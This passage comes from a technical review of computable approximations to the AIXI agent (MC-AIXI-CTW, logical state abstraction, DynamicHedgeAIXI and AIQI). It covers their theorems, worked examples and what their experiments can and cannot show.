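Veness and colleagues prove that the average squared error of their agent's value estimates goes to zero if the next percept depends, by a fixed rule, on a bounded stretch of the past and the agent's context is long enough. They argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible if the environment is also ergodic, but they admit that this argument isn't completely rigorous. They consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, and suggest that later versions could predict whole numbers, floating-point numbers or pixels instead of single bits.

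### Replacing recent bits with questions

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) builds the context from the answers to yes-or-no questions about the history, rather than from the latest bits. If one question is "was the last reading 8 or more?", a tree can branch on it and represent the reward rule above with two leaves. Other questions could be about events hundreds of cycles ago, or a trend over many readings. The answers form a simplified state, from which the agent predicts the next state and reward.

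The designer writes a large set of possible questions, and the program selects those that help to predict rewards. It draws random subsets of the questions and estimates, for every combination of answers and action, whether one reward is much more likely than the others. A question is redundant in a subset if its answer never changes this result, and the program keeps the questions that are rarely redundant. A version of CTW then averages over all the trees it can build from them, and the agent plans by the same kind of sampled search as before.

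Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested this agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks, which link people who can infect each other. This is a more practical problem than the earlier games, and they report that the results support the design. But much of the discretisation now comes from the questions. If the important threshold is 11 and no question distinguishes 10 from 11, the agent can't learn the threshold from more data.

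### Adding models during the agent's life

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) addresses this weakness. Its agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, lets a human operator add new models, each with its own questions, while the agent is running. The designer can therefore correct a poor discretisation without restarting the agent.

The difficulty is how much weight to give a model that has no record. The agent measures each model's log loss in predicting rewards and multiplies the model's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\text{loss}}$ in every cycle, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule. A model that arrives after cycle $t$ starts with the weight

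$$\nu\,e^{-\eta L_t},$$

where $\nu$ is its prior weight and $L_t$ is the total loss of the whole mixture so far. In effect, the agent assumes that the newcomer would have predicted as well as the mixture did. Suppose the mixture has lost 100 nats, an old model has lost 120, and both models have the same prior weight. With $\eta=1$, the newcomer then starts with $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the old model's weight. When memory runs out, a new model replaces an old one.

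Yang-Zhao and colleagues call this the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date. In their experiments, which again included epidemics, the agent adapted quickly to useful new models. But its planning is further from AIXI's in one respect. Each model estimates an action's value under its own policy, and the agent averages these estimates, so it has no single plan that takes into account what it might learn.

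The toy example with programs A and B shows the difference. Suppose we evaluate each model under the policy that is best if that model is true. After going left, the expected total is 4 under A and 7 under B, because B's best policy goes right in the second cycle. With probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the average is 5 for left and 14/3 (about 4.67) for right, so the agent goes left. AIXI values left at 4, because going left won't reveal which program is running. It therefore goes right.

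### Predicting rewards without a model of the world

AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, predicts its own future reward for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't predict percepts or search through possible futures. The name stands for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", where Q is the value of an action, as in Q-learning.

AIQI predicts the discounted reward over the next $H$ cycles, called the return. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is

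$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k},\qquad z_t=\frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M}.$$

The second formula rounds the return down to one of $M$ levels, with an error of less than $1/M$. This rounding is an additional discretisation, because the percepts and actions already come from finite sets.

The agent learns the return of an action only $H$ cycles later. AIQI therefore uses $N$ predictors in turn, where $N$ is at least $H$, each with a copy of the history that includes the return of every $N$th cycle. If $H$ and $N$ are both 4, for example, the predictor for cycle 9 uses the returns of cycles 1 and 5. The return of cycle 5 depends on the rewards of cycles 5 to 8, so it has just become available. AIQI also takes a random action with a small probability $\tau$ in every cycle.

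Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's value and the optimal value eventually stays below any level above a chosen $\varepsilon$. The theorem requires

$$M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad \tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad N\ge H+\log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5},$$

and $H$ must be large enough for the rewards after $H$ cycles to carry at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the total weight. These requirements become stricter as the time step shrinks, partly because the differences between actions shrink too. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an agent that looks about ten seconds ahead, they are:

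| | Cycles of 0.1 seconds ($\gamma=0.99$) | Cycles of 1 millisecond ($\gamma=0.9999$) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels for the return, at least | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability of a random action, at most | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cycles in each return, at least | 917 | 138,149 |
| Number of predictors, at least | 1,307 | 177,268 |

The predictors must also include the true distribution of AIQI's returns among their hypotheses. This distribution depends on AIQI's behaviour, which in turn depends on the predictors. Reflective oracles make such a class of hypotheses possible, but no computer can run the resulting agent. The theorem extends to discounts that fall faster than a geometric one, but not to power-law discounting, whose horizon grows. Because AIQI never stops taking random actions, it will eventually fall into any trap that a few wrong moves can reach, but this loss does not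 count against asymptotic optimality.

AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching a teacher. In a simplified version of a counterexample by Kim and Lee, a safe first move earns 0.2, while a risky one earns 1 if all the following moves are right and 0 otherwise. The teacher completes the risky sequence only 10% of the time. AIQI values the risky first move at 0.1, the teacher's average, and so chooses the safe one. An agent that learned which moves are right would know it could complete the sequence every time.

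In their experiments, Kim and Lee used CTW as the predictor and compared the resulting agent with MC-AIXI-CTW on Rock-Paper-Scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid. Their agent earned more reward for the same computing time because it doesn't have to plan. The comparison puts MC-AIXI-CTW at a disadvantage, since it had only 5,000 cycles to learn Kuhn Poker instead of the 5 million it needed in the original tests. The experiments also set $N$ equal to $H$, which the theorem's conditions exclude.

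They hardly test the rounding of returns either. In the Grid, $M$ was 13, which is the number of possible totals over 12 cycles with a reward of 0 or 1 each. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, $M$ was 9, the number of possible totals over four rounds.

### What the tests can show about AIXI

These experiments show that a Bayesian mixture combined with planning or value prediction can work when a small model class suits the domain, but they don't test the universal prior. The 5 million cycles for Kuhn Poker reflect how a context tree learns from coded bits, so they are weak evidence of how fast AIXI would learn the game. Because the agents are forced to take some random actions, the experiments also don't reveal AIXI's tendency to stop exploring. None of the MC-AIXI-CTW domains seems to contain a trap, so a mistake loses the agent some reward but doesn't prevent it from doing well later.

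The experiments provide even less evidence about continuous worlds. All four papers define their agents for finite sets of actions, observations and rewards. None of the domains used to test MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI is a continuous control task. The only one that clearly never restarts, Rock-Paper-Scissors, has just three actions. A direct test could require an agent to keep a pendulum upright throughout its lifetime, with no reset after the pendulum falls. Repeating the test with several grids and cycle lengths would measure how much finer rounding improves precision and how much it slows learning.
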